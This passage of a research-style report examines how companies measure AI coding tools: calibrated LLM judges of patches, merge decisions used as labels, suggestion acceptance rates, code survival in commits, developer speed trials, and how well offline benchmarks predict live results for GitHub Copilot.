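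*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) correctly objects that chance-corrected measures depend on how rare failures are. A judge that catches 64% of failures and passes 95% of good patches has a π of about 0.61 if 15% of patches fail, but only about 0.28 if 2% do. Failures make up about 15% of Meta's test set and more than half of the merge data, so the π values from the two can't be compared directly.

### Results with a reference patch

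The researchers first tried the loop on labels they could trust, so this experiment did not use the teacher. They took merged changes from Meta's codebase that came with tests and had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt the same tasks. Excluding empty patches, 353 attempts passed the tests and 64 failed. The judge, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did not see the tests. It compared each attempt with a reference patch, the change that Meta had merged.

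One version of the judge scored five weighted checks and compared the total with a threshold. Another returned only pass or fail. The table gives their results on the 85 test patches.

| Judge | Failures caught | Share of rejections that were right | Good patches passed | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, original prompt | 50% | 42% | 89% | 0.36 |
| Rubric, original prompt, new threshold | 69% | 35% | 80% | 0.33 |
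| Rubric, calibrated | 64% | 68% | 95% | 0.60 |
| Pass/fail, original prompt | 38% | 80% | 99% | 0.46 |
| Pass/fail, calibrated | 73% | 53% | 90% | 0.54 |

The calibrated rubric judge caught about 8 of the 13 failures and rejected about 4 of the 72 good patches. With the original prompt and a new threshold, the judge caught about 9 failures but rejected about 14 good patches. Calibration therefore did more than make the judge stricter. The pass/fail judge improved less, because it caught more failures but also rejected more good patches.

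With only thirteen failures, the true share that the calibrated rubric judge would catch could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. The researchers also ran the calibration only once for each judge, so it is unclear how much the result would vary between runs.

Needing a reference patch is a bigger limitation. The patch exists only if someone has already completed the task, which is rarely true of the new changes a company wants a judge to assess.

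### Failures that a patch doesn't show

Without the reference patch, the judge did much worse. With the original prompt, it passed everything. After calibration, this time with the teacher, it caught 5 of the 13 failures in the validation set and had a π of 0.35. Even these results probably overstate its performance, because the same set was used to choose the prompt.

To check whether the failures could be detected without the hidden tests, the researchers ran the teacher on the validation set. It could explain all 72 passes but only one of the 13 failures. For each of the other 12, it answered that the patch reads as correct and only the hidden tests reveal the problem. Some of these failures may still be detectable, since the judge must have caught at least four of the 12. But the published figures imply that the judge also rejected about five good patches, so it may have been flagging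 patches that looked risky without finding the actual faults.

Human reviewers did no better. Two teams of engineers reviewed 56 tasks without knowing the outcomes, spending about five minutes on each. They saw the title, summary and patch, and could rate the patch correct, incorrect or undecidable. One team missed 23 of the 25 failures that the teacher had been unable to explain, and the other missed 22. Each team also missed 10 of the 11 failures that the teacher had explained. The engineers called the patch correct in 54% of their ratings of failed patches.

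The 11 explained failures show the effect of hindsight. The teacher knew the outcome and named specific defects, and four of the five claims that the researchers could check mechanically were right. The engineers didn't know that anything was wrong and missed nearly all of these patches' faults. A label may therefore be very hard for a judge to predict even if the teacher can explain it.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found the same weakness on public code. Three judges assessed patches that 35 versions of a coding agent had written for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks, seeing only the issue and the patch. For the typical version, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the patches that had failed the tests, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted about 66%. Some of those patches may have been good, given the faulty tests that OpenAI found. Another model reviewed a sample of failed patches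 that most of the judges had accepted, and it disputed the test result for 23%. But adjusting for this lowered the judges' average error rates by only two to four percentage points.

Judges also accepted failed patches from stronger agents more often than those from weaker agents on the same tasks. The difference between the better and worse halves of the 35 versions was 21 to 26 points. As agents improve, the mistakes that remain may become harder to see.

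More context helps a great deal. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Ugare and Chandra, also at Meta, gave a model the reference patch, the code of the tests and the whole repository, but didn't let it run the project's code. The model had to trace what each test would do before reaching a verdict. On 200 patches, half of them wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the test results correctly 93% of the time. In one Django case, a patch called `format()`, which looks like a standard Python function. The model searched the repository and found something the patch alone doesn't show, that the file defines its own `format()`, which would crash on the patch's input.

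Some of the remaining errors came from outside libraries whose code the model couldn't read, and others from steps it had assumed instead of tracing. A company that has the test code can usually run the tests too, so the method mainly saves computing costs. In an old system without tests or a reference patch, the model would have to work out for itself which behaviour matters. Reading a patch therefore can't replace running it, and a team that relies on a judge because it has no tests will probably miss many failures.

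### Merge decisions as labels

Shahidi and colleagues then turned to the labels AutoRefine is meant for. One of Meta's agents proposes changes that make code run faster. The team that operates the agent abandons many of these changes as drafts, before code review. Others end after a review.

The teacher examined 512 finished changes. It could not explain the outcome for 60% of changes abandoned after review, 32% of abandoned drafts and 5.5% of merged changes. Many of the changes abandoned after review looked like clean optimizations with no visible defect. When the teacher kept an "abandoned" label, it pointed to problems such as a gain too small to distinguish from noise, or a summary that contradicted its own measurements.

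Reviewers' comments partly support these decisions. Of the 38 unexplained changes for which a comment gave a reason, 24 had ended for reasons outside the code, because they were duplicates, other work had replaced them, or a clean-up program had closed them for inactivity. The other 14 had a problem visible in the code, so the teacher had thrown away useful labels. It also kept 19 labels for which a comment gave a reason, but in 6 of those the reason wasn't in the code, so the teacher's justification was probably wrong.

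Pull requests in public projects are rejected for the same mixture of reasons. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. Only 35.7% had clearly failed on technical grounds, while 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. In a similar sample, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, found that 38% had received no meaningful human review, 23% were duplicates, and 22% had problems in the code.

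A merge is an imperfect label too. Peralta and colleagues found that 15.4% of merged agent pull requests had first needed a reviewer's feedback or corrections. Reviewers can also disagree about whether a patch should be merged, and METR's maintainers disagreed with a third of their own projects' merges.

To measure how many wrong labels the teacher removes, Shahidi and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels on 185 changes. The teacher dropped 13 of the 24 merged changes that were now labeled "abandoned", compared with 16 of the 73 that people had actually abandoned. This modestly reduced the share of wrong labels, from 24.9% to 20.4%.

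The teacher was much worse at the opposite error, keeping 19 of the 22 abandoned changes now labeled "merged". Meta chose this bias because it wanted a judge that rarely blocks good changes. A team maintaining a payment system would probably want the reverse, since merging a bad change could do far more harm than delaying a good one.

### Recalibrating when the agent changes

Meta had already tuned a judge for the speed-up agent on an earlier version of the agent's workflow. The researchers recalibrated it on 125 newer changes, 19 of which the teacher dropped. They then compared the original and recalibrated judges on changes they had not used for training or for choosing the prompt.

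| Changes | π, old judge | π, new judge | Merged changes passed, old and new | Abandoned changes rejected, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 from the current workflow | 0.16 | 0.51 | 6 and 8 of 8 | 4 and 5 of 9 |
| 16 from older workflows | 0.50 | −0.02 | 6 and 5 of 8 | 6 and 3 of 8 |

The rise from 0.16 to 0.51 reflects just three more correct verdicts. The old judge was right on 10 of the 17 current changes, and the new one on 13. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.00 to 0.74. On the older changes, the new judge was right on 8 of 16, no better than chance, while the old judge was right on 12.

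Adding 26 changes used to choose the prompt gives a larger but less independent sample of 43. On this sample, the new judge passed 18 of the 20 merged changes, up from 12, which met Meta's target of 90%. It rejected 12 of the 23 abandoned changes, up from 11, so it still passed nearly half of them. Recalibration therefore mainly made the judge block fewer good changes.

Once a judge is in use, its verdicts can influence the outcomes that later train it. If a team abandons drafts because the judge rejected them, the judge will appear to have been right. Shahidi and colleagues checked for this and found that 36 of the 43 changes came before the judge played a role in the team's decisions. The gain on those 36 was, if anything, larger.

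Li's results also suggest that old calibration is risky, though the method was different. Instead of rewriting a prompt, Li measured a judge's error rates on one version of an agent and used them to correct its scores for the next version. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good patches and 60% of bad ones. The corrected success rate is then

(share accepted − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60)

If the new version succeeds on 60% of tasks and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge accepts 78% of the patches, and the formula gives the correct 60%. But if the new version's failures are more convincing and the judge accepts 66% of them, it accepts 80.4% of all patches, and the formula gives 68%. The formula divides by only 0.30, which magnifies the effect of any change in the judge's error rates. In Li's data, this correction raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5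 points.

Netflix keeps its judges up to date by collecting about 300 new human labels a week during tests. AutoRefine avoids this labeling, but a team still needs some human labels to check whether its judge is learning the right things from merge decisions. Meta's researchers leave that check to future work.

### A merge-conflict judge checked against human labels

*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (Shen, 2026) relied on human labels from the start. A merge conflict arises when two developers change the same lines in different ways and someone has to combine their work. Shen's judge, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares a proposed resolution with the one the developers chose. The study checked the judge but did not adjust it, although Shen calls it calibrated.

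The check used 292 resolutions that older merge tools had produced and people had already labelled as acceptable or not. The judge accepted 117 of the 181 good resolutions and none of the 111 bad ones. Its precision (the share of its acceptances that were right) was therefore 100%, and its recall (the share of good resolutions it accepted) was 64.6%.

These counts give a π of about 0.56, close to the 0.60 of AutoRefine's calibrated rubric judge. But Shen's judge rejected more than a third of the good resolutions, while AutoRefine's missed more than a third of the failures. A team choosing between them would need both error rates, which can't be worked out from a single agreement score.

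Shen then used the judge on 132 resolutions by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An ordinary program also checked whether each resulting file was valid. Five were invalid. Three couldn't be parsed as Java, and two declared the same thing twice. The judge had accepted four of the five.

So the judge's precision was perfect on the merge tools' output but not on the language models' output. This weakens Shen's argument that the judge's acceptance rates are lower bounds on the true success rates. The drop in precision may be partly because the judge was given only the conflicting section, whereas the program checked the file after inserting the resolution. The judge could not have detected a duplicate declaration elsewhere in the file, but a parser or compiler can find such faults reliably and with little computation.

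## Copilot, Google and SWE-chat: what acceptance rates count

Meta used developers' merge decisions to calibrate a judge. Companies more often report such decisions directly, as an acceptance rate. The rate is easy to collect and comes from real work, but it depends heavily on which suggestions a tool shows and how carefully developers read them. Published studies of live use are fairly rare. Borst and Sobernig (2026), in *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems*, reviewed research from 2017 to 2024 and found that most evaluations were offline.

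### Acceptance, cancellation and completed code

JetBrains makes code editors that suggest the next piece of code in grey text, which a developer can insert by pressing the tab key. Its researchers de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, use three measures:

accept rate = accepted suggestions / shown suggestions

cancel rate = cancelled suggestions / shown suggestions

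ratio of completed code = characters inserted by the tool / all characters written

A suggestion counts as cancelled only if the developer dismisses it by pressing escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor. A developer who ignores it and keeps typing has neither accepted nor cancelled it, so the acceptance and cancellation rates usually add up to less than 100%.

Suppose two developers each write 3,000 characters of code, one with tool A and the other with tool B.

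| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 200 |
| Suggestions accepted | 30 | 50 |
| Suggestions cancelled | 20 | 50 |
| Characters per accepted suggestion | 20 | 30 |
| Accept rate | 30% | 25% |
| Cancel rate | 20% | 25% |
| Characters supplied | 600 | 1,500 |
| Ratio of completed code | 20% | 50% |

Tool A has the higher accept rate and interrupts less, with 70 unwanted suggestions against tool B's 150. But tool B supplies two and a half times as much code. Its user sees 100 more suggestions and types 900 fewer characters, or nine fewer per extra suggestion. Whether the reduced typing justifies the extra reading depends on how long a suggestion takes to read, which none of the three measures records. They also don't show whether the code is correct.

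### Copilot and perceived productivity

The acceptance rate owes much of its standing to an early study of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a developer types. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), GitHub researchers Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 people trying Copilot and matched 2,047 responses to the respondents' telemetry. Respondents rated 12 statements from 1 to 5, such as whether they completed tasks faster with Copilot. The researchers averaged the ratings into a score for perceived productivity and compared it with dozens of usage measures.

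Respondents accepted about 27% of the suggestions they saw. Ten minutes later, about 48% of the accepted suggestions were unchanged and 76% were at least mostly unchanged. The acceptance rate had the highest correlation with perceived productivity, at 0.24, while the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of about zero. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a suggestion can be a useful template even if the developer rewrites most of it.

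The correlation of 0.24 is weak, though De Moor and colleagues cite this study as evidence of a strong one. Differences in acceptance account for only about 6% of the variation in the productivity score. The study also compared users of one tool, so it can't show that people are more productive with a tool that has a higher acceptance rate. People who like Copilot may simply accept more of its suggestions and also give it better ratings.

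The acceptance rate can also change while the tool stays the same. Users in the United States accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during working hours on weekdays, partly because different people were coding.

A company can even raise the acceptance rate by making its tool worse. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a tool could cut each suggestion in half and offer the halves one after the other. If tool A did this, its 30 accepted suggestions would become 60, but its 70 rejected ones would still count as 70, because a developer who rejects the first half never sees the second. The acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 46% (60/130), although the developer would get the same 600 characters and press the tab key twice as often. The researchers recommend the acceptance rate for comparing small changes to a model, but not as the only measure of quality.

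### Useful code that fails its tests

Developers can also find code useful when it fails a benchmark's tests. For *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2023), Dibia, Fourney and colleagues at Microsoft asked 49 programmers to rate five models' solutions to HumanEval problems. The programmers considered 90 of the 213 solutions that failed the tests (42%) at least somewhat useful as a starting point, and considered 75 of the 77 passing solutions useful. A programmer could fix one of the failing solutions, for counting even and odd numbers, by adding a call that takes the absolute value.

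Ratings of usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with how little effort the programmers thought a fix would take, compared with 0.62 for whether the code passed its tests. The researchers proposed a score that gives full marks to code that passes and partial marks to failing code, based on how closely its text resembles a correct solution. This score had a correlation of 0.70 with usefulness.

The 42% is not an estimate of how often failing code is useful in practice. The researchers deliberately chose many problems on which test results and textual similarity disagreed, so the sample probably contained more near misses than usual. The programmers also saw a correct solution next to each model's attempt. At work, they would have to notice the missing absolute value themselves. In a legacy system with few tests, they might accept the suggestion as a useful start and never find the mistake.

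### Hiding weak suggestions

Google's code-review assistant illustrates how much an acceptance rate depends on what a company chooses to show and count. When a reviewer comments on a proposed change, a model drafts an edit that the change's author can preview and apply.

*Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023) reports that Google used "not helpful" ratings from an early trial to find patterns in the model's mistakes, then added rules that hid suggestions of those kinds. The acceptance rate rose, although the rules didn't improve the model. Google also made the preview button more prominent, which raised the share of edits that code authors previewed from about 20% to about 40%.

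Authors applied 40% to 50% of the edits they previewed. But they previewed only about 40% of the edits offered, so they applied roughly 16% to 20% of all offered edits. The model met the confidence threshold for offering an edit on only about half of the relevant comments, so the tool resolved roughly 8% to 10% of those comments. A company could call any of these three percentages the tool's acceptance rate.

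JetBrains measured the drawbacks of hiding suggestions. It trained a filter on telemetry to predict which suggestions a developer would accept, and hid the others. The table compares users with and without the filter. The changes are relative, so a 46.5% rise would take an accept rate of 31%, which is typical for JetBrains, to about 45%.

| Language | Accept rate | Cancel rate | Ratio of completed code |
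|---|---|---|---|
| Java | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6% |
| Python | +32.9% | −15.5% | −14.0% |
| Kotlin | +47.6% | −35.0% | −13.9% |

The three declines in completed code are not statistically significant, since each comparison had fewer than 300 users. But a separate test with about 3,500 Kotlin users, in which JetBrains used a second model to decide when to request a suggestion, supports the same trade-off. The accept rate rose by 2.7% and the ratio of completed code fell by 2.4%, and both changes were significant.

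Tool B could do the same. Suppose it hides 100 of its 200 suggestions, including 10 that the developer would have accepted. Its accept rate rises from 25% to 40%, well above tool A's, while the code it supplies falls from 1,500 characters to 1,200. Many developers would welcome fewer interruptions, and JetBrains has good reason to offer them that. But the model still writes the same code, so the higher rate doesn't show whether that code is easier to maintain.

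### Agent code that reaches a commit

Acceptance is harder to define for a coding agent, which can edit files without waiting for a developer to press a key. Researchers can instead count how much of the agent's code developers commit. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed a tool from the company Entire that records sessions and links them to commits. The researchers replayed the agents' edits to trace what happened to each line.

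SWE-chat reports that 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote reached a commit. Developers deleted about 30%, and agents replaced about 8%. Leaving out the lines that agents replaced raises the survival rate to 65.4%. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones, and the developer commits 75 of the 100 lines that remain. The survival rate is 75/120, or 62.5%, if the replaced lines count, and 75/100, or 75%, if they don't.

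The 59.4% comes from the September 2026 edition of the data. In the first edition, from April, the figure was 44.3%. Agents may have improved, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and the share of sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

Survival is probably lower than measured, because a developer who abandons a session without committing anything leaves no record in the data. The data can also understate survival when developers delete an agent's code and put a reworked version elsewhere, but this error seems small. When the researchers checked 100 deletions, they found similar code in the commit in only eight.

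Baumann and colleagues also found that users in Claude Code sessions pushed back in 45.7% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Including interruptions raises this to 50.2%. An LLM judge classified the messages, after the researchers had compared several models' classifications with human labels.

Work can succeed despite frequent pushback. An LLM judge gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers use an agent on 33 issues in projects they had worked on before. The developers resolved about half the issues, and those who worked in small steps and refined the agent's output did better than those who asked for everything at once. The study was small and used a model from 2024, but its result makes sense because a developer who objects has at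 least read the code.

### What survival shows about quality

Deleting a line is fairly good evidence that the developer did not want it, but a line's survival is weaker evidence of quality, since a developer may commit it without reading it. In SWE-chat, 65.0% of agents' lines survived in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents shared the writing. Yet Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security faults, found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, 0.15 in shared ones and 0.12 in those written by people alone.

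The comparison can't prove that less scrutiny caused either difference, because people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects, and Semgrep detects only some faults. But a company that ranked these ways of working by code survival would rank the one with the most known vulnerabilities first.

Survival to the first commit also covers only the start of the code's life. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracks 648,959 lines that people and agents added to 215 open-source projects, all in merged pull requests. At any given time, agents' lines were about 17% less likely to be modified than people's lines in the same projects, with every pull request weighted equally (plausible range 7% to 25%). So there is little sign that developers quickly discard agent code after merging it.

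*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) attributes most of that advantage to Copilot, which works under a person's supervision, rather than to agents in general. It found no detectable difference for Devin, which works more independently, but the within-project comparison covered only 31 projects and could have detected only a difference of roughly threefold or more.

People made 87.7% of the commits that later changed agents' code, so some of that code may survive only because developers are afraid to touch it. Good code can have a lower survival rate if developers edit it often because it is easy to extend.

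### Perceived and measured speed

The Copilot survey measured whether developers felt productive. In a 2025 trial, METR compared how much developers thought AI sped them up with its measured effect. Experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, according to IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer).

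So developers can be satisfied with a tool that slows them down, and their survey answers may be wrong about whether it made them faster or slower. Satisfaction still matters to a company that wants to keep its developers, but it is a different benefit from speed.

The trial used tools from early 2025, and METR (2026) started a second one that August. Among 10 developers from the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more). Among 47 new developers, they took 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the real gain is probably larger, because some developers were no longer willing to work without AI and refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

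Suppose AI would cut a task from 20 hours to 2. A developer who fears having to do it by hand leaves it out of the trial, which then never records the 18 hours saved. Time measurements were also unreliable for developers who did other work while an agent was running. METR called the results "only very weak evidence" about the size of the gain and is redesigning the study.

Surveys avoid this selection of tasks but again rely on people's perceptions. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 2 in March 2026, compared with 1.3 a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong developers' estimates had been in the first trial.

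### More pull requests, less human review

A company can count output instead of asking how people feel. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

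The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. AI may not account for all of this increase. When the researchers compared developers who adopted AI with colleagues in the same month, they estimated a gain of about 46%. They found no sign that people were splitting their work to inflate the count, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

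The most relevant result for legacy code is that starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones. The smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a company whose main system dates from the 1990s shouldn't expect the average gain.

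The usual signs of quality barely changed. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, compared with 91% at the start, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. But the review behind each merge had changed a great deal:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
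| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. If the shares in the table cover the same period, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

A merge in 2026 was therefore weaker evidence that a colleague had approved the code than a merge in 2024. An LLM judge calibrated on the later merges would partly be learning from other automated reviewers. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they had no data on defects, outages or maintainability, so they could have missed slower damage.

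### From commits to software that people use

More merged code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared users of AI tools with similar developers in a sample of more than 100,000 people on GitHub. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

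The gains shrank at later stages. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that developers with AI tools started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The 30% is far below both the 140% and the 180%, but the 140% is probably the better comparison because the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone. The number of new apps rose in four app stores, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total use.

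Their explanation is that people still have to review, test and release the code, and that AI can replace little of this work so far. Maintaining old systems involves a lot of such work. But releases and downloads are poor measures of maintenance. If a company correctly updates the tax rate in its invoice system, its invoices stay right, but nobody downloads anything.

### The invoice patch, counted as a success

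Suppose an agent writes the copied routine from the invoice example, with its "corrected" rounding. The code looks tidy and the tests pass, so the developer commits it on the third of the month. The table compares this patch with the small one, assuming this one adds 60 lines and the small one adds 5.

| | Small patch | Copied routine |
|---|---|---|
| Developer accepts it | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's lines that reach the commit | 5 of 5 | 60 of 60 |
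| Pushback from the developer | None | None |
| Merged pull requests by the thirtieth | 1 | 1 |
| Monthly report on the thirty-first | Matches the invoices | Doesn't match |

The two patches score the same on acceptance, survival and merged pull requests. If the company counts lines or characters, the harmful patch looks twelve times as productive. The developer may also be more satisfied with the harmful patch because it appears to fix an old mistake.

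The report fails 28 days after the commit. The last Copilot check on accepted code came ten minutes after acceptance, and He and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes within 7 or 14 days of a merge. Neither method would connect the failure to the patch. The repair then counts as another merged pull request and raises the company's measured output again.

A longer retention period would help if the repair removed the copied routine. But whoever investigates might instead make the report use the new rounding and delete the old routine. All 60 of the agent's lines would then survive, and the code that had calculated the invoices correctly for years would count as discarded.

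## GitHub Copilot's 2026 editing model: tests, judges and telemetry compared

Companies rarely publish test scores, judge verdicts and usage data for the same models, so it is hard to tell whether the three measures agree. Microsoft published all three for the models behind GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions in November 2026. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, by its CodeAI and VS Code teams, compares the models' scores on stored tasks with what developers did when they used the models. The data don't show that unit tests or an LLM judge could predict the live results. One serious fault also went undetected in both the offline benchmarks and the A/B experiments until Microsoft's staff found it by using the tool themselves.

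Copilot's older system used three models. A completion model continued the code at the cursor, a second model proposed edits within a few lines of it, and a third proposed edits farther away or in other files. The editor called them in a fixed order, starting with the completion model. In one example, a developer had typed `Fa`, and the completion model extended it to `FastingPenguin`. A single model that handles all three tasks changed `Fa` to `Fish`, which suited the rest of the file better.

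Microsoft merged the models in two phases. The first produced a "2-in-1" model for nearby and distant edits, which worked alongside the completion model. The second produced a "3-in-1" model that replaced both. The main aim was to simplify the system and make it faster without making the suggestions worse.

### From 19 cases to live users

Microsoft saved a version of the model every 100 training steps, which gave it far more versions than it could try on users. From late in the first phase, it narrowed them down in four stages:

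1. The model responds to 19 editing situations, most of them based on failures that staff had noticed. An LLM judge compares each response with good and bad examples and passes or fails it.
2. Versions that do well go through four larger offline benchmarks, including one based on unit tests and one based mainly on an LLM judge's predictions of what developers would accept.
3. Staff use the best candidates in their own work, and people rate the suggestions in larger studies.
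4. Randomly chosen users of the VS Code editor receive either a candidate or the current system, usually for at least a week.

If no candidate passes a stage, the team returns to an earlier one. Over the two phases, 24 candidates reached an A/B experiment. Microsoft stopped four of these experiments early, mostly because the candidates were clearly doing worse, and completed the other 20.

JetBrains worked in a similar way on Mellum, its own completion model. *Worth Accepting*, an account by the person who led the evaluation of the first version, explains that the team used offline tests to reject bad configurations and A/B experiments to choose among good ones. Each experiment took weeks, so rejecting bad configurations offline saved a lot of time. A benchmark can be useful for this even if it can't predict which of the good configurations will do best.

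The 19-case check suits this limited role. The 2-in-1 model that Microsoft released passed all 19 cases, but scores fluctuated between nearby versions in the same training run, and the perfect score is partly a result of the team picking one of the best.

### What each measure records

The unit-test benchmark, Augmented HumanEval, removes a single line, several lines or a random stretch of code from a HumanEval solution, and the model must fill the gap. The score is pass@1, which doesn't show whether a developer would have wanted a suggestion at that moment.

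The Pseudo-Online Evaluation uses recorded editing situations. In a third of them, a developer had accepted an earlier model's suggestion. In another third, the developer had rejected it, and in the rest there had been no edit. An LLM judge assesses the new model's suggestion in light of the earlier one and its outcome. The main result is the judge's acceptance rate divided by its rejection rate, so rates of 34% and 23% give a ratio of about 1.5.

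These scores are not fully independent of the model's training. Microsoft used the same recorded situations to calibrate the judge that rewards the model during training, revising the judge over 24 rounds in a process similar to AutoRefine's. The model may therefore score well on the benchmark only because it learned to satisfy this judge.

Online, Microsoft counts how many suggestions each user sees, accepts, dismisses and ignores. It also counts accepted and retained characters, which are those a user has accepted and not reverted after 30 seconds or 5 minutes. This measure predates the new models; in 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* advertised a 20% increase in it and a 12% higher acceptance rate.

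Retained characters have an advantage over the acceptance rate, because a company can't raise them by cutting each suggestion in half. But they measure volume, so the total can rise even when a developer accepts fewer suggestions and keeps a smaller share of each. Suppose a developer accepts ten 30-character suggestions and keeps 80% of the text, or 240 characters. With a new model, the same developer accepts eight 50-character suggestions and keeps 65%, or 260 characters.

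### Guardrail metrics

Most of these live measures serve as guardrail metrics, which must not get worse while a company improves something else, such as speed. Microsoft requires a candidate to cause no statistically significant decline in any of them. That condition is easier to meet in a small experiment, where only large declines reach significance. The final 2-in-1 candidate met it even though users dismissed 16.0% more suggestions, because the 95% interval included zero, running from 3.1% fewer to 35.1% more.

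Microsoft's teams acknowledge that a non-significant difference doesn't prove that two systems are equivalent. They also check how wide the intervals are and hold a candidate back if staff find serious faults.

A stricter approach is a non-inferiority test, in which the company decides beforehand how large a loss it would tolerate and then must rule out anything larger. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends testing guardrail metrics for both non-inferiority and deterioration. If Microsoft had set the limit for accepted suggestions at a 5% loss, the 2-in-1 candidate would have failed, since its interval included a loss of 12.0%. The gain in speed was much more certain, with suggestions appearing 6.8% sooner, give or take two percentage points.

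### Offline scores against live results

With 20 completed experiments, Microsoft could check whether candidates with better offline scores also did better with users. The table gives rank correlations, which compare the order of the candidates on two measures. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relationship. The teams analysed each phase separately because the baselines differed.

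| Offline score | Live measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, gaps of several lines | Retained characters, 30 seconds | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Unit tests, gaps of several lines | Retained characters, 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Judge's acceptance-to-rejection ratio | Dismissals | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Judge's acceptance-to-rejection ratio | Retained characters, 30 seconds | 0.06 | −0.55 |
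| Judge's acceptance-to-rejection ratio | Retained characters, 5 minutes | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Simulation Tests, total score | Dismissals | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Test accuracy was at most weakly related to retained characters. The judge's ratio did better on dismissals, since users dismissed fewer suggestions from candidates that the judge favoured. But the ratio had no consistent relationship with retained characters, and in the second phase the candidates the judge favoured tended to produce fewer of them. This may be because a cautious model avoids bad suggestions but also withholds some useful ones, as JetBrains's filter did.

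Users dismissed more suggestions from the candidates that scored higher on Simulation Tests, which replay recorded editing sessions and give points for good suggestions. This is the strongest correlation in the table, and it runs opposite to what the test should show. The higher-scoring candidates also tended to show more suggestions, so the score may largely reflect how often a model makes suggestions.

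None of the correlations was significant after Microsoft corrected for the number of comparisons. Most were calculated from only eight to ten experiments per phase. With ten, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant even without a correction. The 95% interval for the judge's correlation of −0.71 runs from −0.95 to −0.09, and the one for −0.45 runs from −0.92 to 0.34, so the judge could predict dismissals very well or hardly at all.

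The true relationships may also be stronger than these figures indicate. Every candidate had already passed some offline screening, and Microsoft had stopped the experiments of four others, so the comparison lacks many of the bad models that should be easiest to identify with a benchmark. The live results are also noisy, since a single experiment typically measured the change in retained characters only to within six to nine points, enough to put similar candidates in the wrong order. A team therefore shouldn't use these benchmarks to choose the best candidate, but the data are no reason to stop using them to reject bad ones.

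### Faults that the measures missed

During the first phase, two candidates matched the existing system on the offline benchmarks and had clean results in their A/B experiments. Staff who then used them found that they suggested edits too often, duplicated code and put new lines in the wrong place. In a typical placement error, a developer is adding a `password` field after `email` in several parts of a form's code, and the model writes the right line but inserts it before `email`.

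Such a mistake can change what a program does. In the invoice example, the line that applies the charity discount belongs before the line that calculates the tax. If it were one line lower, a charity would pay tax on the full price, for a total of $97.50 on a $100 item instead of $96.75. The company's new test would catch this, but Copilot's telemetry could still record a successful suggestion. The developer might also move the line and keep every character. Placement errors may have been too rare to affect averages over all suggestions.

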